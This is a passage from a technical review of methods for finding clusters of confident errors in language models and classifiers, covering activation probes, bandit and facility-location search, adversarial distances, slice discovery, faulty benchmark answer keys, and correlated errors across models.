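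Both studies also argue that confident errors are a distinct kind of error rather than noise, because they recur under different introductions. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors under two introductions overlapped by 41 per cent on average, compared with 14 per cent for randomly chosen errors. This shows that the errors are not random, but it is weaker evidence that they are a distinct kind. A model's certainty about a question probably changes little with the introduction, so errors at the upper end of a continuous scale of certainty would also overlap more than random ones.

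In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. Separate questions check whether the model knows the relevant facts about each scientist.

| Model | Errors, all questions | Errors when it knew both facts | Errors when it did not | Share of errors made despite knowing both |
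|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |

The last column can mislead because it doesn't account for how often a model's knowledge covered both facts. For Gemini, this was true of 98 per cent of all questions, and those questions produced 80 per cent of its errors. The middle columns show that such knowledge greatly reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, these five configurations made almost no errors, so the difficulty lay in recalling and using the facts together.

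Hu and colleagues suggest that common associations from training override the decisive fact. A simple preference for famous names does not explain the results, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. More specific associations, such as one between a person and an award, might still be responsible, but the researchers could not examine the training data to check.

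### Can a model's internal state reveal these errors?

Methods that reject uncertain answers will miss confident errors almost by definition. In their second study, Simhi and colleagues found that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, caught more of these errors than methods based on certainty or special prompts. Probes trained on errors from one style of introduction also worked nearly as well on another, which suggests that the activations contain a fairly general sign of error.

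Hu and colleagues had much less success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the scientist questions. Detectors that used its activations had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and those based on uncertainty had 0.53 to 0.58, close to guessing. A detector that could compare the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.987, but those profiles contained the information needed to work out the answer. The comparison therefore shows the value of outside evidence more than the weakness of the other detectors.

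Kazei found that a model's activations can predict whether its answer will be correct better than the question alone can, but the margin depends on the model. The study trained probes on activations from just before a model began its answer, and compared them with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words and topic. The comparison matters because a probe may only learn which questions are hard. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness 25 points better than the best question-only classifier. The margin was only 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the gap.

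Kazei also searched 32,768 internal features of Qwen3-1.7B for one that marked confident wrong answers and found none, though refusals had a clear marker. The features captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so a marker for errors could exist outside them. Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which might explain its stronger signal, but Kazei did not test this.

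Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Simhi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but differences between the questions may explain more of it. Trivia questions vary widely in topic and difficulty, and a probe could use that variation to predict errors. The scientist questions all have the same form and compare similar people, so they give a probe fewer such clues. Running Kazei's question-only classifiers on the trivia errors would show how much of the probes' success came from the model's internal state and how much from the questions.

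## Methods for finding clusters of confident errors

Researchers have to find a group of questions on which a model's confidence is poorly calibrated before they can recalibrate it, and their choice of method depends largely on how many marked answers they have. Chen and colleagues trained a decision tree on thousands of answers, which they could mark because a database supplied the facts. Often nobody has marked a model's answers, and a specialist may have time to check only a hundred.

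### Why checking doubtful answers misses these errors

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues call confident errors "unknown unknowns" and errors made with low confidence "known unknowns". Their example is an image classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may rely on colour alone and confidently label a white dog as a cat.

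When only a few answers can be checked, starting with the ones the model was least confident about can miss its confident errors. If a model has given 1,000 answers with less than 70 per cent confidence, a specialist who checks the 100 least confident will not see any answer given with 97 per cent confidence. This method is usually used to choose new training examples, and it works well for that.

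Checking confident answers at random finds errors, but slowly. If one confident answer in 50 is wrong, 100 random checks will find two errors on average, which is too few to show a pattern. An earlier approach, a game called Beat the Machine, paid people to find web pages that a classifier mislabeled, and paid more for mistakes made with high confidence.

### Bandit search

Lakkaraju and colleagues instead let an algorithm choose which answers a person should check. The algorithm sees only the classifier's inputs, answers and confidence scores. It has two stages:

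1. Divide the confident answers into groups with similar inputs and similar confidence. A short rule describes each group, such as the presence of certain words or image patches.
2. Check one answer from each group. After that, keep choosing the group that looks most promising, check a random answer from it and update the estimates.

The second stage is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each group gets a score that combines the share of errors found so far with a bonus for being little explored:

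score = share of checked answers that were wrong + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of checks so far and *n* is the number in that group. Suppose a person has made 20 checks. Ten were in group A and found four errors, so its score is 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17. Two were in group B and found none, so its score is 0 + 1.73 = 1.73. The algorithm picks group B next, because two right answers are weak evidence that the group has few errors. The full version also subtracts a penalty for each check and gives less weight to old results as a group runs out of unchecked answers.

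On the cat and dog images, this search did better than random checks, checks of the most doubtful answers, and two methods that looked for images unlike the training data. Most of its checks soon went to white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and few went to white cats.

The method assumes that errors are concentrated in certain parts of the data and that the available features can distinguish those parts, as Lakkaraju and colleagues state. If either assumption fails, the search does no better than chance.

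Language models' errors seem to be concentrated, at least in some tasks. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) tested short pattern-matching filters on model-generated text in specialised formats. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writing MLIR, a language used inside compilers, three filters caught 51.7 per cent of the errors. One of them, which looked for three operations that don't exist, caught 35 per cent. Other errors fit no such pattern.

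### The standardized discovery ratio

Counting the errors that a search finds is a poor way to judge it. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, point out that a well-calibrated model should be wrong 35 per cent of the time when its confidence is 65 per cent, the usual threshold in this research. A search can therefore find plenty of errors just above the threshold and reveal nothing about the model. They propose a different measure, adapted from one that medical statisticians use for death rates:

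standardized discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the checked answers

The ratio divides the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence. Fifty answers at 95 per cent confidence should contain 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 errors, so a search that finds 10 has a ratio of 4. A ratio of 1 means that the search found as many errors as expected. The ratio is unstable in small samples. Even if the 95 per cent confidence is accurate, about one in ten sets of 50 answers will contain five or more errors, which gives a ratio of at least 2.

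The ratio can reveal a low-accuracy group that average calibration hides. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers at 90 per cent confidence, with 45 per cent accuracy in one group of 100 and 95 per cent accuracy elsewhere. Checking 50 answers at random should find about five errors, for a ratio of 1, while checking 50 from the low-accuracy group should find about 27, for a ratio of about 5.5. The ratios differ because of grouping loss.

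### Facility-location search

Maurer and Bennette also designed a search that looks for errors the confidence scores don't predict. It borrows from the problem of where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Here the "warehouses" are the errors found so far, and the value of a set of them is:

value = sum of ln(1 / (1 − confidence)) over the errors found − average distance from each answer to the nearest error found

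An error at 95 per cent confidence scores ln 20, or 3.0, while one at 70 per cent scores 1.2. The distance term makes the search less likely to keep collecting near-copies of the same mistake. After each check, a logistic regression re-estimates every answer's chance of being wrong from its features and confidence, and the search picks the answer with the highest expected gain.

Maurer and Bennette compared four searches on four datasets, with 100 checks each. On the cat and dog images, the facility-location search had a median ratio 1.6 times that of both the bandit search and the search that checks the most doubtful answers first. On two sets of film-review sentences, all four searches did about equally well. The classifiers for those sentences were most overconfident just above the 65 per cent threshold, which is where a search that prioritises doubtful answers starts. Such a search can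 therefore work, but only if the overconfidence is in that range, which can't be known before checking.

### Adversarial distance

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, take a different approach. They alter an image's pixels slightly, again and again, to find a small change that makes the classifier give a different answer. They then compare the size of that change with what is typical for images that received the same confidence:

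adversarial distance = change needed − change expected at that confidence

A strongly negative distance means the answer was unusually easy to overturn, which suggests that the classifier's confidence had a fragile basis. A person checks the images with the lowest distances first, and ranking them requires no marked answers.

The adversarial search was tested on cat and dog images with a classifier that had seen no black cats in training. Its first 20 checks found errors at four times the expected rate. After 50 checks the rate was still more than twice what was expected, while the other searches stayed close to the expected rate. Checking the most doubtful answers found more errors in total, but only about as many as the confidence scores predicted. The first errors the adversarial search found were mostly dogs with light fur or on a light background, which pointed to the actual fault. Bennette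 and colleagues had recalibrated the classifiers beforehand, so general overconfidence is unlikely to explain the excess errors.

In most of these experiments, the researchers created the weakness by removing part of the training data. Leaving out one kind of animal, for example, produces a neat cluster of errors. Errors that arise naturally may be more scattered, which would reduce the advantage of these searches.

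### What carries over to language models

The discovery ratio can be applied to language models unchanged, because it needs only a confidence score and a mark for each answer. Bandit search also needs little adaptation, since an investigator could group questions by their embeddings and have a person mark the answers the search selects. Facility-location search would work on embeddings too, but a logistic regression with hundreds of inputs and only 100 marked answers would mostly fit noise. The embeddings would therefore need to be compressed before the search, as Maurer and Bennette did with their features.

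Adversarial distance is harder to apply to text, because text changes a word at a time rather than by tiny amounts as pixels can, and adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to other numerical data by training a neural network to imitate the classifier and using that network to find the direction in which to change each input. Its only test on text reduced each sentence to ten numbers, and according to the paper, the method will probably work less well with many more. For a language model, one could count how many rewordings that don't affect the right answer it takes to change the model's answer, and compare that count with those for other answers given at the same confidence, though none of these studies tried this.

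The 2021 experiments also suggest using a faster method to find a few errors, then starting the facility-location search from those. That search started slowly because its regression learns little until the search has found an error. On one dataset of speech sounds, it eventually matched the adversarial search's ratio of about 2.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the logic of bandit search directly to language models. It uses a language model to write new test questions, so the search isn't limited to a fixed set. At each step, the system either moves to a new topic or writes variations on an earlier question. It chooses using a score much like the one above, which combines the failure rate so far with a bonus for options it has explored little. The model that writes the questions can search the web and run code to establish the right answer.

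Starting from MMLU questions, ProbeLLM generated questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong 38 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68 per cent. These figures differ from ordinary error rates because the search favors questions that the model gets wrong. It also favors faulty questions, because a wrong reference answer can cause a correct response to be counted as an error. ProbeLLM's checks on the reference answers are therefore essential.

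### Clustering answers that someone has already marked

A benchmark comes with an answer key, so researchers can check every answer. They then have to find which errors belong together, a task called slice discovery. A slice is a group of inputs with something in common, and an error slice is one on which the model does badly.

Suppose a model has answered 10,000 benchmark questions, 6,000 of them with at least 90 per cent confidence. Its average confidence on those 6,000 is 95 per cent, and 420 of its answers to them are wrong. An investigator could proceed like this:

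1. Turn each question into an embedding.
2. Keep the 420 confident errors.
3. Run a clustering algorithm on them. HDBSCAN, a common choice, looks for dense regions and leaves isolated points out.
4. For each cluster, add back the confident right answers from the same region, and compare the number of errors with the number expected.
5. Describe what the questions in the cluster have in common.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. A cluster made only of errors has an error rate of 100 per cent by construction, and it may be large only because the benchmark has many questions of that kind. The table shows two clusters from this invented case, with an average confidence of 95 per cent in each region:

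| Region | Confident answers | Wrong | Expected wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive percentage changes | 80 | 36 | 4 | 9.0 |
| American history | 800 | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| All confident answers | 6,000 | 420 | 300 | 1.4 |

The history cluster contains more errors, but no more than the model's confidence predicts. The percentage cluster, which would include the coat question, is the one to investigate.

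Questions that the tested model answered correctly also help describe a cluster. ProbeLLM gives a language model a few errors from the middle of each cluster and some from its edge, with each edge error paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. If the describing model saw only the errors, it might write "percentage problems". If the tested model gets single percentage changes right, the describing model can be more exact and write, for example, "problems where a second percentage applies to a new base".

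The clusters also depend on what is embedded. Embedding only the questions tends to group them by topic, so a cluster can mix several kinds of mistake. ProbeLLM therefore has a language model describe each error and embeds the question and description together. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by how 18 models performed on them, with less weight on the text. From 1,253 hard tasks, it found 25 clusters, most of which combined tasks from different benchmarks that a topic-based method might have kept apart. However, the clusters were not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of 0.119 (scores near 0 mean that clusters overlap, and 1 means that they are completely distinct).

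### What counts as a cluster

Slice-discovery methods also differ in the shape of the groups they look for. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits a mixture model to the embeddings, the correct labels and the evaluated model's predicted probabilities together. A mixture model treats the data as a blend of overlapping clouds of points, so each Domino cluster is a cloud of similar inputs that share a label and get similar predictions from the evaluated model.

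Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define a cluster by its connections. They link each input to its nearest neighbours and measure a slice's compactness as the number of links inside it divided by its number of members. A slice of 50 questions with 300 links among them has a compactness of 6. The slice can be long or curved, because its members need only have close neighbours in the slice and can be far from its centre. The algorithm then looks for the slice that maximises

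total loss + *λ* × number of links inside the slice

where the loss measures how bad each prediction was and *λ* sets the importance of the links. The user fixes the size of the slice in advance, say 5 per cent of the data.

Yu and colleagues compared methods on a benchmark of 886 image-classification settings with known error slices, checking the ten inputs that each method placed most firmly in its slice. For slices made up of a rare kind of image, 61.1 per cent of the new method's ten inputs belonged to the known slice, compared with 52.5 per cent for Domino. The advantage was similar for the other two kinds of slice. On text, the new method also found a much more concentrated group of errors than Domino. BERT, a small language model, recognised 61.2 per cent of toxic comments overall, 56.1 per cent of those in Domino's slice and only 25.2 per cent of those in the new method's slice. However,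 the user fixes the slice's size, so the new method will return a slice of that size even if the errors are scattered.

Mapper, an older tool from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how shapes connect, produces a network. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, used it like this:

1. Reduce each embedding to a single number, such as its position along the direction in which the data vary most.
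2. Divide the range of that number into 40 intervals, each overlapping its neighbours by 30 per cent.
3. Within each interval, cluster the inputs by their full embeddings. Each cluster becomes a node of the network.
4. Join two nodes if they share an input, which can happen because the intervals overlap.

Each node is a small neighbourhood, and a chain of joined nodes is a larger region. The network can show that two groups of errors are connected or that one region branches, whereas ordinary clustering only lists separate groups. The network broke into fragments when the number of intervals was set above 50 and lost detail when it was set below 30.

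Rair and colleagues applied Mapper to RoBERTa after training it to recognise offensive tweets. They looked at tweets on which five human annotators had split three to two. In 98 per cent of the connected regions Mapper found, the model gave at least 90 per cent of the tweets the same label. The annotators' majority labels were that uniform in only 31.5 per cent of regions. Rair and colleagues interpret the model's uniformity as overconfidence, but they did not measure its probabilities. The embeddings came from the layer that feeds directly into the final decision, so tweets that lie close together will nearly always receive the same label, whether or not the model is confident.

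### Do these methods find the errors of language models?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested Mapper and three other methods on errors by GPT and Claude models. They used questions with existing labels, such as the school standard that each mathematics problem tests, and treated a label as a known weakness if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such weaknesses among 49 standards, and they accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent. A language model then scored how well each method's descriptions matched the known weaknesses, with higher scores for better matches:

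| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo, school mathematics | Claude 3 Sonnet, school mathematics | GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show GPT-4o all the errors and ask what they share | 3.67 | 2.86 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| Ask GPT-4o how the errors differ from the right answers | 2.40 | 3.29 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| Cluster the embeddings, then describe each cluster | 3.13 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
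| Build a Mapper network and merge error-heavy nodes | 3.00 | 3.62 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

The simplest method, a plain request with no clustering, was best or joint best in five of the seven comparisons in the full study, while Mapper ranged from best to worst. These results are a reason to try a plain request first, at least when all the errors fit into one prompt. However, the test favours methods that describe errors by school topic, because the known weaknesses were topics. A method that found a real cluster spanning several topics would get little credit for it.

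### Asking people which errors belong together

A person can often see at once that two errors are alike. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 answered that Montreal is further north than London, and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, and both place the colder city further north. A person who noticed this pattern could check whether other errors fit it, and an algorithm could choose which errors to show them.

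Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on online comments from a toxicity dataset. They represented each comment by Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations and trained a small classifier to recognise members of a slice, repeatedly obtaining a label for the comment with the least certain prediction. For a slice called "disagree", defined by readers' reactions, a small neural network reached 85.8 per cent accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels (2 per cent). A simpler classifier reached 83.0 per cent with 1,000 labels (about 8 per cent). These results are the basis for the paper's claim that 2 to 10 per cent of the labels are enough. Its two other set-ups for the same slice used 1,460 and 3,500 labels but were less accurate.

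Slices with obvious vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, while "sad" and "disagree" were harder. The accuracy figures are difficult to judge without knowing how common each slice is, because always answering "no" gives high accuracy on a rare slice.

Requesting labels for the least certain comments is sensible here, although it fails as a way to find confident errors. The method uses the small classifier's uncertainty about where the slice ends, which labels on borderline comments help to reduce, and doesn't use the language model's confidence in its own answers. The experiment used slices that people had already defined, so it shows how few labels a method needs to map a known group, but gives less evidence that the method could discover a new one.

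### Sorting failures by cause

The methods so far group questions. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, group failures by what went wrong. EvalTree, by contrast, sorts questions by the ability they require. ErrorMap works in two stages:

1. A language model reads each wrong answer beside the question, any reference answer and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, finds the first major mistake and gives it a short label.
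2. A language model groups the labels into categories, revises the categories as it sees more labels, and assigns every failure to one. It can then divide each category in the same way.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran ErrorMap on about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, roughly a tenth of the total. The result, ErrorAtlas, sorts errors into 17 categories. The most common are logical reasoning errors, followed by answers that leave out something the question required, then computation errors. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, including MMLU-Pro, about 44 per cent of the errors were more technical than logical, such as miscounting or omitting part of the answer, so a low score on those benchmarks only partly reflects weak reasoning.

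The categories covered 95.2 per cent of the failures. When a second model was given a failure's assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92 per cent of the time. This test is lenient because a random category will often be obviously wrong. ErrorMap also assumes that each answer marked wrong is wrong. If the answer key were faulty, the first model would look for a mistake in a correct solution and might well report one.

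Grouping errors by cause is also less useful for warning people than grouping them by type of question, because nobody can tell in advance that a question will lead to a "computation error". Someone about to ask about successive percentage changes can recognise the topic and check the answer.

### Adding confidence to the methods that ignore it

Most of the methods that researchers have tested on recent language models don't use confidence at all:

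| Method | Inputs needed | Labels needed | Use of the model's confidence | Output | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit search | Features, answers, confidence | A few, chosen during the search | Sets the threshold and helps form groups | Errors and described groups | None; text and image classifiers |
| Facility-location search | Features, answers, confidence | A few, chosen during the search | Sets the reward for each error | Spread-out errors | None; text and image classifiers |
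| Adversarial distance | Inputs that can change slightly, repeated access to the model | None to rank, a few to check | Sets the expected distance | Ranked list of suspect answers | None; image and numerical classifiers |
| Domino | Embeddings, predicted probabilities | All answers marked | Part of the clustering | Clusters | BERT as a classifier |
| Manifold compactness | Embeddings, losses | All answers marked | Indirect, through the loss | One slice at a time | BERT as a classifier |
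| Mapper | Embeddings | All answers marked | None | Network of neighbourhoods | RoBERTa; GPT and Claude models |
| ProbeLLM | Starting questions, access to the model | None; it establishes the answers itself | None | New failures and described clusters | 12 models |
| Active Slice Discovery | Activations or embeddings | Marked answers and some slice labels | None | Classifier for one slice | Llama-3.1-8B activations |
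| ErrorMap | Questions and written answers | Wrong answers identified | None | Categories of causes | 83 models |

One small change would bring confidence into several of them. Instead of counting each error as 1, an investigator can give every answer an excess error:

excess error = (1 if wrong, 0 if right) − (1 − confidence)

A wrong answer at 95 per cent confidence scores 0.95, and a right one scores −0.05. At 40 per cent confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.40 and a right one −0.60. The sum of the scores over a group is the number of errors beyond the number expected from the model's confidence. For the percentage questions above, the sum is 36 − 4 = 32, and for the history questions it is zero.

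Mapper could merge the nodes with the largest total excess error, and the manifold-compactness method could use excess error in place of the loss. ProbeLLM could use excess error to decide where to search next, which would steer the search away from questions the model answers with low confidence. Active Slice Discovery could start from a few confident errors and ask people which others resemble them.

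ErrorMap doesn't assign right answers to categories, so it can't provide an expected number of errors for each one. It could instead sort confident and doubtful errors separately and compare each category's share of the two groups. If misread instructions made up 10 per cent of the doubtful errors and 30 per cent of the confident ones, the model's confidence would seem to give little warning that it had misread a question.

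These methods work only if the confidence scores are roughly right overall. Mistral-7B's stated confidence in birth dates was far too high, so almost any group of those questions would show a large excess of errors. An investigator should first recalibrate the scores on separate data, as Bennette and colleagues did with their image classifiers, or compare each group's ratio with the ratio for all the answers.

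## Checking that a cluster is real

In the invented benchmark run, the model made 36 confident errors on questions about successive percentage changes, compared with the four expected from its confidence. There are four reasons to doubt this apparent weakness: the answer key could be wrong, the excess could be due to chance, the description could also fit many questions the model gets right, or the finding could have no practical use.

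### Is the answer key right?

If the answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer gets scored as a confident error, and one writer's misunderstanding can lead to wrong keys for many similar questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found that many answer keys in GSM8K treat percentage growth and depreciation as linear. In a key with this mistake, the coat's price would end up unchanged.

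To test for this, someone should solve the 36 questions without seeing the key or the model's answers. If the key is wrong on 30 of them, six errors remain where the model's confidence predicts four, so there is no longer a cluster. The checker should also solve some questions where the model's answer was marked correct, because a wrong key can give credit for a wrong answer.

On some older benchmarks, faulty questions cause most of the remaining errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took questions from 15 benchmarks that developers considered nearly solved and inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One question describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but its key says 2, the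 number of cookies in each bag. The table shows the average number of errors per model:

| Benchmark | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning | Share caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
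| MMLU high-school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

This method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key.

Answer keys are harder to check when few people can answer the questions. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists review all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, who accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or key the specialists had changed. The ratio of the two gains implies that about a quarter of the tested questions had been changed in this way.

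On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 per cent and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. If the new answer keys are correct, many of its apparent confident errors were right answers. Language models suggested some of the changes, which may have biased the new keys towards models' answers, but specialists made the final decisions and did not treat agreement among models as proof.

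Models' confidence can also help show whether the fault is in the question or the answer key. When the specialists repaired a faulty problem statement, models' average confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 points. If the question is clear and only the key is wrong, there is no such reason for confidence to be low. Low confidence may therefore point to a badly written question. If models confidently disagree with the key, that is a reason to check the key first.

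Truong and colleagues chose which questions to check by comparing many models' results. If a benchmark's total score reflects a single ability, models that get one question right should be more likely to get the others right too. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass breaks this pattern. They ranked questions by their average correlation with the rest, and reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 had a fault. Some faults were in the grading, as when a program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

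A sound question can show the same pattern if strong models share a misconception that weak ones lack, so a person still has to check each flagged question. The method also needs a varied set of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

### Why agreement between models does not settle it

Several strong models may confidently give the same answer, different from the key's, and still be wrong, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different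 companies.

Wrong answer keys inflate these figures, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error. The effect should be largest for accurate models, which make few real errors, so it could explain part of their higher agreement.

Correlated errors make extra votes much less valuable. If every pair of models has the same correlation between its errors, then *n* models are worth:

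effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine LLM judges, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of open models that judged whether statements were true. The chance that both accept a false statement is:

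*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the shares are 10 and 5 per cent, two models with independent errors would both accept 0.5 per cent of false statements. Two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would both accept 2.5 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues also used probes to read each model's judgment from its activations. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent for pairs from the same family.

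Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that confident errors recur across different companies' models more often than chance would predict, so requiring high confidence does not remove the problem either.

Unanimous answers are also less reliable on harder questions. According to *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when eight candidate answers to a medical question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 13 to 22 per cent of the time on three benchmarks and 79 per cent on the hardest. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models unanimously contradicted the answer key on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of these were grading errors, and the paper treats the other four as shared mistakes.

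Unanimous disagreement with the answer key is still worth following up, because the key can be much more likely to be wrong in those cases. Suppose 5 per cent of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and three models all give the right answer to 80 per cent of those questions. Suppose they also give the same wrong answer to 3 per cent of the questions with correct keys. They will then unanimously contradict the key on 4 + 2.85 = 6.85 per cent of all questions. The key will be wrong in 58 per cent of those cases, more than ten times the overall rate, and the models will be wrong in the other 42 per cent.

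The main benefit of selecting questions where models unanimously contradict the answer key is a shorter list to check. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that the models it compared did so on 134 of the 1,500 questions in MMStar.

### Could the cluster be chance?

Suspicious clusters can appear even if a model has no weak spots and the same 5 per cent chance of error on each of 6,000 confident answers. If an investigator divides the answers by topic into 150 groups of 40, each group should contain two errors on average. The chance that a particular group contains six or more, at least three times the expected number, is only 1.4 per cent. But with 150 groups, about two will reach six errors, and the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent. An investigator who reports only the worst group will therefore usually report a cluster that arose by chance.

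One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent significance level by the number of groups. The threshold here becomes 0.033 per cent, so a group of 40 would need nine errors to be significant.

This correction works only if the investigator fixes the groups before looking at the errors. Many clustering methods use the errors to define the groups, so they in effect search far more groups than they report, and the number to divide by is unknown. The percentage cluster would remain significant after almost any correction, since 36 errors in 80 answers is far more than chance would produce, but most real clusters are less extreme.

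A better remedy is to write down the cluster's description and test it on fresh questions. The investigator then tests one group instead of picking the worst of many, so no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. If the original excess of errors was due to chance, the error rate should fall back to about 5 per cent.

Vendrow and colleagues did this with two patterns, each of which they first noticed in a single wrong answer. In the first, some models named the earlier event when asked which of two events happened second. The researchers generated new questions of this kind, and three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, failed more than 85 per cent of them, while other models had no trouble. In the second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that 4,422 students on six-seat buses need 737 buses, then rounded up to 738, although there was no remainder. On new problems whose answer was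 a prime number, it made this mistake 20 per cent of the time.

### Does the description fit?

A cluster can be real but have a misleading description. Suppose someone labels the percentage cluster "percentage problems", and the benchmark contains 800 of those. If the model has its usual 5 per cent error rate on the 720 outside the cluster, it gets 36 of them wrong. Adding the 36 errors in the cluster gives 72 in 800, or 9 per cent. A user who took the label as a warning would avoid using the model for percentage problems, even though it gets 91 per cent of them right.

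Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often this happens with a model that detects objects in photographs. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs from two slice-discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and, for comparison, random selections of the model's errors. The students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for all photographs of the same kind of object.

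| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Domino was the only algorithm with a statistically significant advantage over random errors. A student's description was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the photographs in a group. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in an algorithm's group fitted the description, it was correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent across all the algorithms' groups. Three students who saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

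Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms cause the problem by looking for errors. For example, an algorithm may pick out mainly the photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong. The group then looks coherent and has a high error rate, even if the model generally does well on such photographs.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, cite this finding and offer a way to check a description against every example it fits. Their tool, SemSlicer, works like this:

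1. Turn the description into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?"
2. Have a strong language model answer the question for a few sample texts.
3. Give those samples to a smaller, cheaper model, which answers the question for every text in the dataset.
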